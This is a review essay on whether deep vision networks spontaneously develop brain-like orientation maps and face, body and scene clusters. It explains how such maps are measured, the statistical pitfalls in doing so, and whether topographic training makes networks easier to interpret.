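# Do brain-like orientation maps and category clusters emerge spontaneously in deep vision networks, and do they make the networks easier to interpret?

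## Maps in the visual cortex and the layout of units in a deep network

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, processes input from the eyes. In humans and other primates, neurons in this region that respond to similar things tend to lie close together, an arrangement neuroscientists call topography. In the first visual area, neighbouring neurons respond to edges at similar angles, and the angle shifts gradually across the surface. In later areas, some patches respond more to faces, bodies or places than to other things.

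Deep networks are computer programs that pass an input, such as a photograph, through many layers of simple computing units. Training on examples adjusts the connections between units until the output is mostly right. In networks trained on images, some units come to respond to edges at particular angles and some to faces, much as neurons do. Researchers disagree about how far this resemblance goes. They ask whether a network also develops the cortex's maps, and whether the images and the task are enough to produce them or the training rule has to favour similar responses in neighbouring units. They also ask whether maps make a network easier to understand.

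### Orientation maps

Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive visual input. Adjacent points in the visual field excite adjacent points in V1, an arrangement called a retinotopic map. Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, note that every mammal studied so far has one. Many V1 neurons respond to edges, each within a limited range of angles. The angle that draws the strongest response from a neuron is its preferred orientation. In cats and primates, neurons with the same preferred orientation form columns 0.2 to 0.7 millimetres across that run through all six layers of the cortex.

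An orientation map is the layout of orientation preferences across the surface of the visual cortex. Its most recognisable feature is the pinwheel, a point with columns for all the different angles arranged around it like the spokes of a wheel. A pinwheel gives one patch of the visual field a full set of edge detectors. According to *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, columns with the same preference typically lie about a millimetre apart, but the pattern never exactly repeats. The arrangement of pinwheel centres still differs statistically from that of randomly scattered points.

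Most of these maps come from intrinsic optical imaging. The experimenter shows an animal striped patterns at one angle after another while shining red or green light on its cortex. Active areas hold more blood, or more blood that has given up its oxygen, so they reflect less light. The method covers a wide area, but its resolution of about 50 micrometres is too coarse to separate single neurons. To see individual neurons, researchers use two-photon calcium imaging, which covers a much smaller area and relies on a fluorescent marker that lights up in active cells.

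Not all mammals have orientation maps. In rodents and rabbits, most V1 neurons still prefer a particular angle, but neighbours have unrelated preferences, a layout known as salt-and-pepper. Poor eyesight does not explain the difference, because Ibbotson and Jung report the same layout in the grey squirrel, which sees well and has a large, well-developed V1. They proposed several species that might help settle the question, including the wallaby, a marsupial. Two years later, Jung, Almasi and colleagues imaged wallaby cortex and found pinwheels (*Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, 2022). Marsupials split from the other mammals in these studies about 160 million years ago, so rodents and rabbits now look like the exception.

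Calling the mouse visual cortex "salt-and-pepper" is a slight exaggeration. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that nearby neurons have more similar tuning than distant ones. The effect is weak but statistically significant, and they compare the result to a degraded version of the maps in other mammals.

Researchers don't yet know why some species have pinwheels. One common idea, which Jung and colleagues describe, is that the maps keep the connections between neurons short while still covering every angle at every location. Ibbotson and Jung favour a predictor in the eye, the ratio of cell density at the centre of the retina to density at its edge. Species with a ratio above seven have orientation columns, and those with a ratio below four have random layouts, though Ibbotson and Jung concede that some species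 fit the theory badly. The wiring idea matters most for artificial networks, because long connections use tissue and energy in a brain, but distance makes no difference to a network in software unless its designer adds a penalty for it.

### Patches for faces, bodies and places

Signals travel from V1 through further areas to the ventral visual cortex, which lies on the underside of the brain and supports object recognition. Brain scans there show domains for faces, places, text, bodies and tools. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* points out that these domains have consistent positions in adults and appear across primate species, which suggests that genes or regularities of experience strongly constrain them. The best known are named for their anatomical location and category, such as the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area.

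Labels such as "face-selective" are comparative. *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, for instance, marks cortex as face-selective where the response to faces exceeds the average response to all the other categories by a set statistical threshold. A face-selective patch may therefore also respond to other objects, such as teapots, but less strongly.

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, describe two larger patterns around these patches. One region of cortex responds more to animals and its neighbour to inanimate objects, and a similar division separates things that are large in real life from things that are small. Face, body and scene patches fall in predictable places within these patterns. Cars and shoes have no highly selective patches.

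It is hard to tell from adult brains which property organises the cortex, because the properties occur together. Face domains also favour warm colours, curved shapes and the centre of gaze, while scene domains favour straight-edged shapes and the periphery. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, use artificial networks partly because they allow experiments that brains do not. A modeller can change the images or the training rule, train the network again and see whether the domains still form.

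### How a convolutional network arranges its units

The standard network for this work is the convolutional network. Each unit in its first layer takes input from a small window of the image, called the unit's receptive field. The unit multiplies each pixel value in the window by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive. The weights determine which feature the unit detects. If they are positive on one side of a diagonal line and negative on the other, the unit responds strongly to a diagonal edge.

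Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it, so its units draw on larger parts of the image and respond to more complicated patterns. The last layer gives a score for each category. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

What makes the network convolutional is weight sharing: it applies the same detectors at every image position. Leaving out some details, the response of detector *c* at position *p* is

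y(c, p) = max(0, Σ w(c, q) · x(p + q)),

where *x* is the input and the sum runs over the positions *q* in the window. The weights *w* depend on the detector and on the place within the window, but not on *p*. All the responses of one detector, one for each image position, form a channel. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* includes a picture of one such channel in AlexNet, a widely used convolutional network. Each pixel of the picture stands for one unit, and its colour shows how strongly that unit responded to a photograph with a face in it.

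Weight sharing is useful in engineering because the network can learn a detector once and use it everywhere, but it is biologically implausible. Lu and colleagues object that when one neuron's connections change, the change is not copied to other neurons across the cortex. They instead use locally connected networks, which keep the small windows but learn separate weights at each position, so *w* in the formula also depends on *p*. On a set of natural images in 565 categories, their locally connected network was less accurate, classifying 37% correctly compared with 43% for their convolutional network.

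A unit in a convolutional network is identified by its image position and its channel. The image positions automatically give the network a retinotopic layout, since units at neighbouring positions have neighbouring windows. The channel number is only a label, so swapping channels 7 and 52 along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Channels therefore have no spatial arrangement, and the channel for faces can't be near or far from the channel for bodies. The same is true of units in a locally connected network that share one window.

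A deep network has a map of features only once somebody has given its units positions on a two-dimensional grid, a simulated cortical sheet. Lu and colleagues, for example, place the units of each layer on a sheet from the start and add a spatial loss, a term in the training objective that penalises neighbours for having different weights. Doshi and Konkle instead leave a trained AlexNet unchanged and fit a self-organising map to the activity of a late layer of 4,096 units. This algorithm arranges new units on a grid, here 20 by 20, so that neighbours come to represent similar inputs. Both results count as topographic networks, in which units have positions and training or later arrangement makes nearby units behave alike.

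### Specialised units and clustered units

The word "spontaneous" conflates two claims. The first is that some units specialise, for example by responding more to faces than to other categories. The second is that units with the same specialisation lie together. If 40 of the 400 units on a sheet respond mainly to faces, they could form a single patch or be scattered across it, and neither their number nor the strength of their responses would show which. Mouse V1 has specialisation without much clustering, since many of its neurons respond best to a particular orientation but form hardly any map.

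Papers in this field use "emerge" both for units specialising in a task and for units forming a spatial layout. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, and found that the networks divided themselves into separate systems for the two tasks. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News, in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, that this happened "without being given a face-specific nudge". The finding concerns which units do what, not where those units would lie on a sheet.

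Doshi and Konkle report that face-selective regions emerge at particular locations, which are set by an algorithm designed to put similar things side by side. The category clusters of Lu and colleagues likewise emerge under a loss that favours similar neighbours. Both groups specified that neighbours should be alike, without specifying a face patch. Whether to call these maps "spontaneous" is partly a matter of taste, but experiments can show which ingredients a map needs.

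### What it means to interpret a network

Engineers design a network's training procedure, but they do not write the computation that training produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that computation by studying the network's internal parts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for an interpretation. The parts it identifies should correspond to concepts, and changing those parts should change the network's behaviour in the way the interpretation predicts. The second condition is needed because a unit that responds to faces might play no role in the network's decision that an image contains a face.

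Some units in a deep network are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one understandable concept. Many are polysemantic and respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, such as dog snouts and bicycle wheels. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share units. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic units can also arise when a network has enough units to give each concept its own.

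A sparse autoencoder is a tool for untangling such mixtures. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity *h* of a layer as a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where *D* is the part that does the rebuilding. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in *z*, with λ setting the balance. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

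The names given to features can mislead. A vision transformer mixes information from across the whole image at every layer, so the spot where a feature is most active is not always the spot that causes the activity. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was the better name.

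Activation patching directly tests whether part of a network's activity affects its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with a language model. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with part of the activity overwritten by the saved values, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. With images, one could copy the activity of a group of units from a run on a face into a run on a car. If the score for "face" rises sharply, the copied activity was sufficient to shift the answer towards "face". Copying from the car run into the face run tests whether the network needs those units to recognise the face. The two tests can give different results, for example when either of two groups is enough for recognition, so that disrupting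 one has no effect. Setting units to zero, known as ablation, is less precise because it removes everything the units carry instead of only what differs between the two inputs.

### The positions in dispute

There are three main views on the origin of maps. The first is that the task and the data are enough to produce them. This view usually starts from the work of Dobs and colleagues. If a network that has to recognise both faces and objects divides into specialised parts to do so, the cortex may be organised as it is simply because that organisation solves the task well. Their evidence is about specialisation, so the view needs a further argument to explain the layout of units.

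Doshi and Konkle argue that the map is latent in the representation. In their account, a trained network already represents some images as more similar than others, and spreading that structure smoothly over a sheet is enough to produce patches for faces and scenes, with no special mechanism for either.

Another view, contrary to both, is that maps need a spatial pressure during learning. Lu and colleagues trained locally connected networks with and without the spatial loss, on the same images and task. The networks trained without it developed salt-and-pepper layouts.

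Whether maps make a network easier to interpret is a separate dispute from how they arise. The hope is that a patch of neighbouring units could serve as an understandable part of the network, larger than a single unit and easy to find. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested this in vision transformers using sparse autoencoders and activation patching. Patching the units most active for a category changed the output more, relative to patching randomly chosen units, in networks trained with a strong spatial loss than in those trained without it. The loss did not make individual units more selective.

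## How orientation maps and category clusters are measured

Researchers map a network by measuring each unit's preference, such as an angle or a category, and how those preferences are arranged across the sheet. Some of the choices they make in these measurements make a map look smoother than it is.

### A unit's preferred orientation

The method for measuring orientation comes from animal experiments. Researchers show gratings (parallel light and dark stripes) to the network at several angles and record how strongly each unit responds. Lu and colleagues used eight angles, equally spaced between 0 and 180 degrees. Their stripes repeat every three pixels so that more than one cycle fits into the window of a first-layer unit.

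A grating also has a phase, the position of its stripes. A unit that detects a light bar in the middle of its window responds strongly when a light stripe falls there, but weakly or not at all when a dark stripe at the same angle does. Lu and colleagues therefore showed each angle at various phases and kept each unit's strongest response.

The researcher then combines the responses into one angle. The usual method is to double every angle first, so that 0 and 180 degrees become the same direction on a full circle. Without doubling, edges at 1 degree and 179 degrees would average to 90 degrees, even though they are nearly parallel. Each response becomes an arrow that points in the doubled direction, and its length is the strength of the response. The researcher adds up the arrows and halves the angle of the total to get the preferred orientation.

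Suppose a unit's responses are 4, 2, 0 and 2 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Doubling the angles gives 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When the responses are added as arrows at the doubled angles, the two arrows of length 2 point in opposite directions and cancel. This leaves an arrow of length 4 at 0 degrees, so the unit prefers 0 degrees. Without the doubling, the same responses would give a preference of about 35 degrees.

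The length of the total arrow shows how strong the preference is. Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, measure this with the circular variance,

CV = 1 − |Σ r(k) · exp(2iθ(k))| / Σ r(k),

where r(k) is the response to angle θ(k) and exp(2iθ) is an arrow of length one at the doubled angle. Selectivity is 1 − CV. In the example it is 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds to only one angle has a selectivity of 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them has a selectivity of 0.

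Reporting selectivity is important because the procedure gives almost every unit a preferred angle. A unit with responses of 2.1, 2, 2 and 2 prefers 0 degrees, but its selectivity is only about 0.01. A map that shows only preferred angles gives it the same colour as a strongly selective unit that prefers 0 degrees.

### Preference for a category

For categories, the researcher shows the network photographs of several kinds of thing and compares each unit's responses to one category with its responses to the rest. A common score is d-prime:

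d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's responses to the target category, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the same quantities for all the other images. If a unit's mean response is 6 to faces and 4 to everything else, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases, its d-prime for faces is 2/2, or 1.

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, use a t statistic instead:

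t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of images. The t statistic measures how strong the evidence is that the two means differ, so it grows with the number of images. Dehghani and colleagues used 144 images in each of four categories. With that set, the unit in the example would have a t of about 10.4. With a quarter as many images its t would be 5.2, but its d-prime would still be 1. A fixed cut-off on t therefore picks out more units when the researcher shows more images.

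The d-prime formula printed by Lu and colleagues takes the absolute value of the difference between the means. A unit with a mean response of 2 to faces and 4 to everything else would then score 1 for faces, the same as the unit that responds more strongly to faces. Lu and colleagues then assign each unit to the category with its highest d-prime. If a unit doesn't respond to faces but responds with a strength of 4 to both tools and places, its mean response to faces differs from its mean response to the other categories by 4. For tools, the difference is only 2, so the unit would count as a face unit. If the analysis followed the printed formula, some of the "face" clusters may be mislabelled, because their units respond less to faces than to other categories.

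### Giving an ordinary network a layout

Testing whether a topographic network is unusually smooth requires comparing it with an ordinary network, whose channels have no positions. Lu and colleagues give them positions by "unfolding" each layer. A layer with H × W image positions and C channels has C units at each image position. Unfolding arranges those units in a square, √C units on each side, and places the squares next to each other in the order of the image positions, producing a sheet of H√C × W√C units. With 64 channels, each square is 8 by 8 units.

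In a convolutional network, every tile contains the same detectors in the same order, so one pattern repeats across the sheet, which limits some scores in advance. If the 64 channels include all the preferred angles, every angle lies within about a tile's width of every unit, and no cluster can be much wider than a tile. A locally connected network doesn't have this limit, so it is the better comparison for testing what a spatial loss does.

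The order of channels is arbitrary, and unfolding uses the order the software stored, which is one of about 10⁸⁹ possible orders for 64 channels. A disordered result shows that training didn't put the channels in a smooth order, though one could still exist. A self-organising map would be one way to look for it.

Deb and colleagues, like Dehghani and colleagues, give each channel of a convolutional network a single position on the sheet, so a layer with 64 channels becomes an 8-by-8 sheet. This sheet lays out only features, whereas the sheets of Lu and colleagues lay out both features and the visual field. A cluster with a radius of three units would cover a large part of the 8-by-8 sheet but a tiny part of Lu and colleagues' larger sheets, so cluster sizes from the two designs aren't comparable.

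Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, place the units of their ordinary networks on a grid at random. Because the placement is random, a researcher can repeat it many times to see how much clustering occurs by chance.

### Smoothness and clustering

The simplest measure of layout compares the weights of neighbouring units using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights. It is 0 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, 1 if the lists are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues define smoothness as 1 divided by the average distance between neighbours. Smoothness therefore changes most when the distance is small, so reducing the distance from 0.02 to 0.01 raises smoothness from 50 to 100. Their spatial loss penalises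 the same distance, so a high score mostly confirms that the training worked.

Another approach uses responses instead of weights. Researchers correlate the responses of each pair of units across many images, then plot the correlation against the distance between the units. The curve falls with distance on a smooth map and is flat on a random layout. Deb and colleagues define smoothness as the highest correlation on the curve minus the lowest. Dehghani and colleagues divide that difference by the lowest value. A curve that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and one that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 both score 0.4 by the first definition, but they score 0.8 and 4 by the second. Two papers can therefore report very different smoothness for similar maps.

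Weight-based and response-based measures can also give different results. Lu and colleagues point out that two units may detect different features and still respond together, because those features often occur in the same images.

Moran's I is a more general statistic, which geographers also use. For values *a* at N positions it is

I = (N / Σ w(i, j)) · Σ w(i, j)(a(i) − ā)(a(j) − ā) / Σ (a(i) − ā)²,

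where ā is the mean, and w(i, j) is 1 if *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first two sums run over all pairs of positions and the last over all single positions. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025), which applies the measure to networks that process sound, gives its range as −1 to 1. Positive values mean that neighbours are alike, values near zero mean a random layout, and negative values mean that neighbours tend to differ.

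In a row of four units with the values 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean is 0.5 and each value deviates from it by 0.5. The product of neighbouring deviations is +0.25 for each of the two matching pairs and −0.25 for the middle pair. Counting each pair in both directions, the products add up to 0.5 and the weights to 6. The squared deviations add up to 1, so Moran's I = (4/6) × (0.5/1) = 1/3. In the row 1, 0, 1, 0, no neighbours match, and I = −1.

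A researcher can judge whether a score is high by comparing it with scores from shuffled maps. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) describes how to do this by shuffling the values among fixed positions many times and recalculating I each time. In the row of four, two of the six possible arrangements score 1/3, so that score is not evidence of clustering. The same score on a sheet of several hundred units would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

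Moran's I works for quantities such as d-prime but not for raw orientation angles, because it treats 1 degree and 179 degrees as far apart, although these orientations differ by only 2 degrees.

Lu and colleagues measure cluster size by how far one has to go from each unit to find units with all eight preferred angles. For categories, they measure the distance needed to find a face unit, a tool unit and a place unit. Larger clusters increase these distances, but so do rare preferences. If only 1% of units preferred 45 degrees, the nearest one would be about five units away on average, even on a shuffled sheet. If all eight angles were equally common, a shuffled sheet would usually have them all within about three units. A fair test therefore compares the network's map with a shuffled copy of the same preferences.

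Local entropy measures how varied the units' orientation preferences are in one part of the sheet. Lu and colleagues slide a window of 8 by 8 units across the first layer and calculate −Σ p ln p, where *p* is the share of units in the window that prefer each of the eight angles. Entropy is 0 if all the units prefer the same angle, and ln 8 (about 2.08) if equal numbers prefer each angle. The calculation ignores how units are arranged inside the window, so low entropy indicates a uniform region, but high entropy doesn't distinguish a pinwheel from a random, salt-and-pepper arrangement of the same units.

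### Counting pinwheels

To find pinwheels, Lu and colleagues go round the eight neighbours of each unit and add up the changes in preferred angle. Around a pinwheel centre, the preferences pass through all the angles once, so the changes add up to 180 degrees in one direction or the other. In a smooth region, they add up to zero. They warn that the method is sensitive to noise and to its settings, and can find several adjacent pinwheels where there should be one, so they keep only the strongest in each neighbourhood.

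Noise can produce false pinwheels with this method. If every unit had an independent, random preferred angle, the changes in angle around about half of all units would add up to a nonzero total, so a salt-and-pepper map would seem full of pinwheels. A pinwheel count is meaningful only if the map is smooth around each centre.

Neuroscientists usually report pinwheel density, which accounts for the map's scale. It is the number of pinwheels in an area of Λ², where Λ is the map's period, the distance over which the preferred angles typically repeat. In animals with pinwheels, the density tends towards π (about 3.14), whatever the period. *Emergent Orientation Maps* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses pinwheel density to compare a simulation of V1 with real brains. It measures Λ with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different lengths.

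Suppose a map has 12 pinwheels in 4 square millimetres and a period of 1 millimetre. Its pinwheel density is 3. If the researcher had measured the period as 1.2 millimetres, the density would be 4.3, because the formula squares the period. The estimate is even less reliable on small sheets, which hold only a few periods and pinwheels. On an 8 by 8 sheet, one extra pinwheel can change the result considerably.

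### How clusters can appear where there are none

A cluster's label depends on the images used to identify it. Lu and colleagues took their face photographs from a faces-only dataset and their place and tool images from a general one. A unit could therefore score as face-selective by responding to the framing or background typical of the face dataset rather than to faces. The study's ten "tool" categories include tables, books and guns, so a tool cluster might be better described as a cluster for man-made objects.

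The units identified also depend on which categories are compared. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) find their object region by comparing responses to objects with responses to words, and the units they identify also respond strongly to bodies.

Researchers also use different stimuli to measure orientation tuning. Truong and Hasson show their networks a narrow wedge that turns around the centre of the image, and treat units that respond at two opposite positions as tuned to orientation. Because the wedge covers a different part of the image at each step, the resulting map also depends on which parts each unit favours, so it isn't directly comparable with one made from gratings.

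A threshold that labels the top 1% of units as selective will always yield some, however weak their preferences are. A minimum cluster size helps only if it is large enough. Dehghani and colleagues count a group as a patch if it has at least three neighbouring units. If 40 face units were scattered at random across a 20-by-20 sheet, one or two groups of that size would probably form. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024), a study of a topographic language model, uses a much stricter minimum of ten units.

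The choice of threshold can reverse a result. Truong and Hasson looked for units whose responses correlated above a certain level and measured how far apart those units were. In one experiment, they compared networks trained to give neighbouring units similar activity with randomly placed units. The correlated units were closer together in the trained maps at thresholds up to 0.6, but further apart at 0.8.

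**Smoothing.** Rathi and colleagues blur their model's activity before they calculate selectivity, because each point in a brain scan also averages over many neurons. Their blur is two units wide at half its height. If the units' activity were independent noise, that blur alone would make direct neighbours correlate at about 0.7. Without the blur, they report only moderate clustering. Blurring is reasonable for comparing a model with a brain scan. To find out whether a network has a map at all, it is better to leave the blur out, or to apply it to shuffled units as well.

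Blurring can also create pinwheels. Averaging random preferences over nearby units produces a gradually changing pattern, with pinwheels wherever the averaged arrows cancel out. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) reports pinwheel-like points in a smoothed map of a simulated fly's visual system. Similar preferences also cluster in the paper's unsmoothed maps, so the evidence for clustering is stronger than the evidence for pinwheels, which the smoothing may have created.

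Using the same images to select units and to measure their preference makes a lucky preference look real. A network responds identically each time it sees the same image, but the choice of images is partly chance, and among thousands of units, some will prefer a particular set of face photographs by luck. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoid this problem by using one part of the stimuli to find a region and the other part to measure its responses.

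### Comparing seeds and epochs

Researchers treat networks trained from different random seeds like individual animals in an experiment. Lu and colleagues trained five networks of each type, and Truong and Hasson trained ten for each setting.

If a training method reliably produces maps, networks with different seeds should have similar cluster sizes, smoothness and pinwheel densities, but their face clusters can be in different places. In the last layer of Lu and colleagues' networks, every unit draws on the whole image, and the spatial loss treats opposite edges of the sheet as neighbours, so the loss is the same wherever a cluster forms. Averaging the maps from five seeds would mostly blur the clusters away, even if each network had clear ones.

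Patterns on the sheet can appear in the same positions across training runs only if something anchors them. In the earlier layers, the image anchors them because each part of the sheet receives input from a particular part of the image. A shared starting point can also anchor them. AlKhamissi and colleagues start from a network that another group had already trained, and initially link each position on the sheet to one of that network's units. Two runs from that start might put a cluster in the same place because both began with the same arrangement of units.

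Researchers can still test whether face clusters tend to lie next to body clusters. One option is to shift and rotate each map until it matches another as closely as possible. This search will find some agreement even between random maps, so researchers need to run it on shuffled maps too, for comparison.

Comparing epochs, or passes through the training images, is easier because each unit stays in the same place. Researchers can follow each unit from the untrained network onwards and see whether the map forms before, during or after the rise in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues use a stability index, which amounts to 1 minus the ratio of the average change in preferred angle to 45 degrees. The index is 1 if no unit has changed, 0.8 if the average change is 9 degrees, and about 0 if the two maps are unrelated. Because they compare each stage with the final map, the index has to reach 1 at the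 end, but it can show how early in training the map approaches its final form.

Networks may also stop training at different times. Ranka and colleagues stopped training each network when it no longer improved, after about 87 epochs on average without the spatial loss and 67 with a weak one. Comparing the finished networks therefore mixes the effect of the spatial loss with that of training time.

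The most common statistical problem is treating many measurements from a few networks as independent. Ranka and colleagues trained three networks per setting and measured the effect of patching for 20 image classes in each. With one average per network, the p-value was 0.082, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The p-value fell below 0.0001 when they treated the 60 combinations of class and network as separate measurements.

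The 20 classes in one network share the same starting weights and training, so their results tend to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, the 60 measurements would carry about as much information as six independent ones. The smaller p-value is good evidence that these particular networks differ across many classes, but much weaker evidence of what would happen with new seeds. Three seeds are too few to rule out an effect, so the larger p-value isn't evidence against one.

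Treating units as independent samples is even riskier. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a t of 27.4 for the face preference of 339 units in one model, although the d-prime is only 0.36. Their spatial loss trains neighbouring units to respond alike, so those units are far from independent.

A safer method is to calculate one number per network and compare the networks. A permutation test makes this comparison by reassigning the networks to the two groups in every possible way and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With five networks in each group there are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008. With three in each group there are only 20, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however large the effect is.

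## The view that the task and the images are enough

On this view, a visual system, natural or artificial, can develop a face area from its task and images alone. MIT News quotes Kanwisher as arguing that the brain has a separate system for faces "because that is what an optimized solution looks like".

There is strong evidence from networks trained in several different ways that units specialise, but much less evidence that specialised units end up next to each other.

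### Separate parts for faces and objects

Dobs and colleagues first tested networks trained to recognise only objects or only faces. Each kind did poorly on the other task. Features that separate a dog from a car apparently don't help much in telling two people apart. If one set of general-purpose features had been good enough for both tasks, a shared system would have been enough.

Networks trained on both tasks formed two systems that are only partly separate. According to MIT News, the early stages do general visual processing and only the final stages have parts dedicated to faces, as in the brain. Sharing the early stages makes sense because edges are useful for recognising almost anything.

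Dobs and colleagues also found segregation for visual categories other than faces, to varying degrees, and conjecture that the same pressure shaped the brain.

One weakness of this evidence is that the experimenters chose the tasks. A network trained with one set of labels for faces and another for objects might separate the two because its labels do. Training a network without labels is a stronger test.

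### Selectivity without labels

Self-supervised training uses images without labels. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet this way on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Their main method, Barlow Twins, makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and the network turns each version into a list of numbers. Training then minimises

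Σ (1 − C(i, i))² + λ Σ C(i, j)²,

where C(i, j) is the correlation, across many photographs, between entry *i* of the list for one version and entry *j* of the list for the other. The second sum covers only pairs in which *i* and *j* differ. The first term makes the two versions of a photograph produce similar lists. The second makes the entries independent of each other, so that they don't all carry the same information. Neither term refers to a category.

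To find selective units, the researchers then used the images that neuroscientists use to locate category areas in brain scans. They found separate groups of units for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In the first layer after the convolutional ones, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four categories. The units had the same preferences on a second set of 400 images, which were in colour instead of grey and showed a wider range of objects.

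Prince and colleagues ran lesion experiments in which they set all the face units to zero throughout the network. They then measured how well a simple classifier could name the contents of photographs from activity in the network's late layers. With the network intact, the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses 61.5% of the time. Zeroing the face units lowered this top-five accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points in the ten categories that depended most on them. Zeroing the scene units instead raised accuracy in the same ten categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the damage using another, so picking the worst cases didn't inflate the drop. When they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units, the damage hardly varied between categories.

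ImageNet has no "face" category. The categories most impaired by losing the face units included several breeds of dog, along with seat belts and cradles, which often appear in photographs with people. Losing the word units impaired the recognition of insects. The network therefore uses these units to recognise more than the category they are named after.

Lesion results need careful interpretation. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites work showing that single-lesion experiments can give a biased picture of what causes what, even when two lesions produce opposite deficits. Prince and colleagues also found that silencing face units only in the earlier layers reduced a later layer's responses to faces more than its responses to other categories. This suggests that the face units of successive layers form a route through the network.

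Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, compared such units with the brain areas they are supposed to model. They studied eight self-supervised versions of ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. In the last layer tested, 3.6% of units were face-selective and 3.2% were scene-selective. They then showed 40 kinds of image to the networks and to 32 people in a brain scanner. Across these kinds, the average response of the face units correlated at 0.73 with that of the fusiform face area, and the average response of the scene units correlated at 0.93 with that of the parahippocampal place area.

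Two systems could show a fairly high correlation just by separating faces from everything else. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the preferred category, and the correlations fell only to 0.59 and 0.83, so much of the resemblance lies in weaker preferences among the remaining images. In both the networks and the brain, face-selective responses were higher for rounded objects than for straight-edged ones, and higher for animals than for inanimate things. The preference for animals remained even when the researchers scrambled the pictures into unrecognisable textures that kept some of the original statistics.

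The match is incomplete, particularly for faces. The fusiform face area responds more to cartoon faces than to objects, but only one of the eight networks did the same, and four had the opposite preference. Four networks responded more to eyes alone than to objects, and three responded less. In five networks, the scene units were more sensitive to the size of the picture's content than to whether it showed a scene or an object, whereas category mattered more in the corresponding brain area.

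Some of these failures may come from the training images. The parahippocampal place area responds more to an empty room than to several pieces of furniture, but in half the networks the scene units responded more to the furniture. Janini and Cichy point out that ImageNet photographs usually focus on objects, and only 2 in a sample of 1,000 showed an empty room. Self-supervised training removes the labels, but the results still depend on which photographs people chose.

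### Removing the preferred category

If face selectivity comes from general visual features, a network might develop it without seeing faces. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, tested this by training networks from random weights to predict how four human brain areas, including the fusiform face area, respond to photographs of natural scenes. The networks received no category labels, but their units came to detect heads, people or signs, depending on which area the network was trained to predict.

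The researchers then retrained the networks without any images of the area's preferred category, and most of the selectivity remained. They conclude that these areas respond to general patterns that are especially common in the preferred category but also appear to some extent in other images.

This is good evidence that the fusiform face area isn't an isolated face detector. It is weaker evidence that a task and a set of images can produce face selectivity, because the network was trained to reproduce the activity of adult brains that had seen faces all their lives. If the face area responds a little to a round clock and less to a bookshelf, a network that learns to copy those responses picks up part of the area's tuning without being trained on any faces. The experiment shows that responses to other images reflect face tuning, but not how the brain acquired that tuning.

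### Face-selective units before training

A more radical claim is that face selectivity needs neither images nor a task. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights. Its last convolutional layer has 13 × 13 image positions and 256 channels, or 43,264 units. On average, about 250 of them responded more to faces than to other images at a significance level of 0.001. Chance alone would produce no more than about 43.

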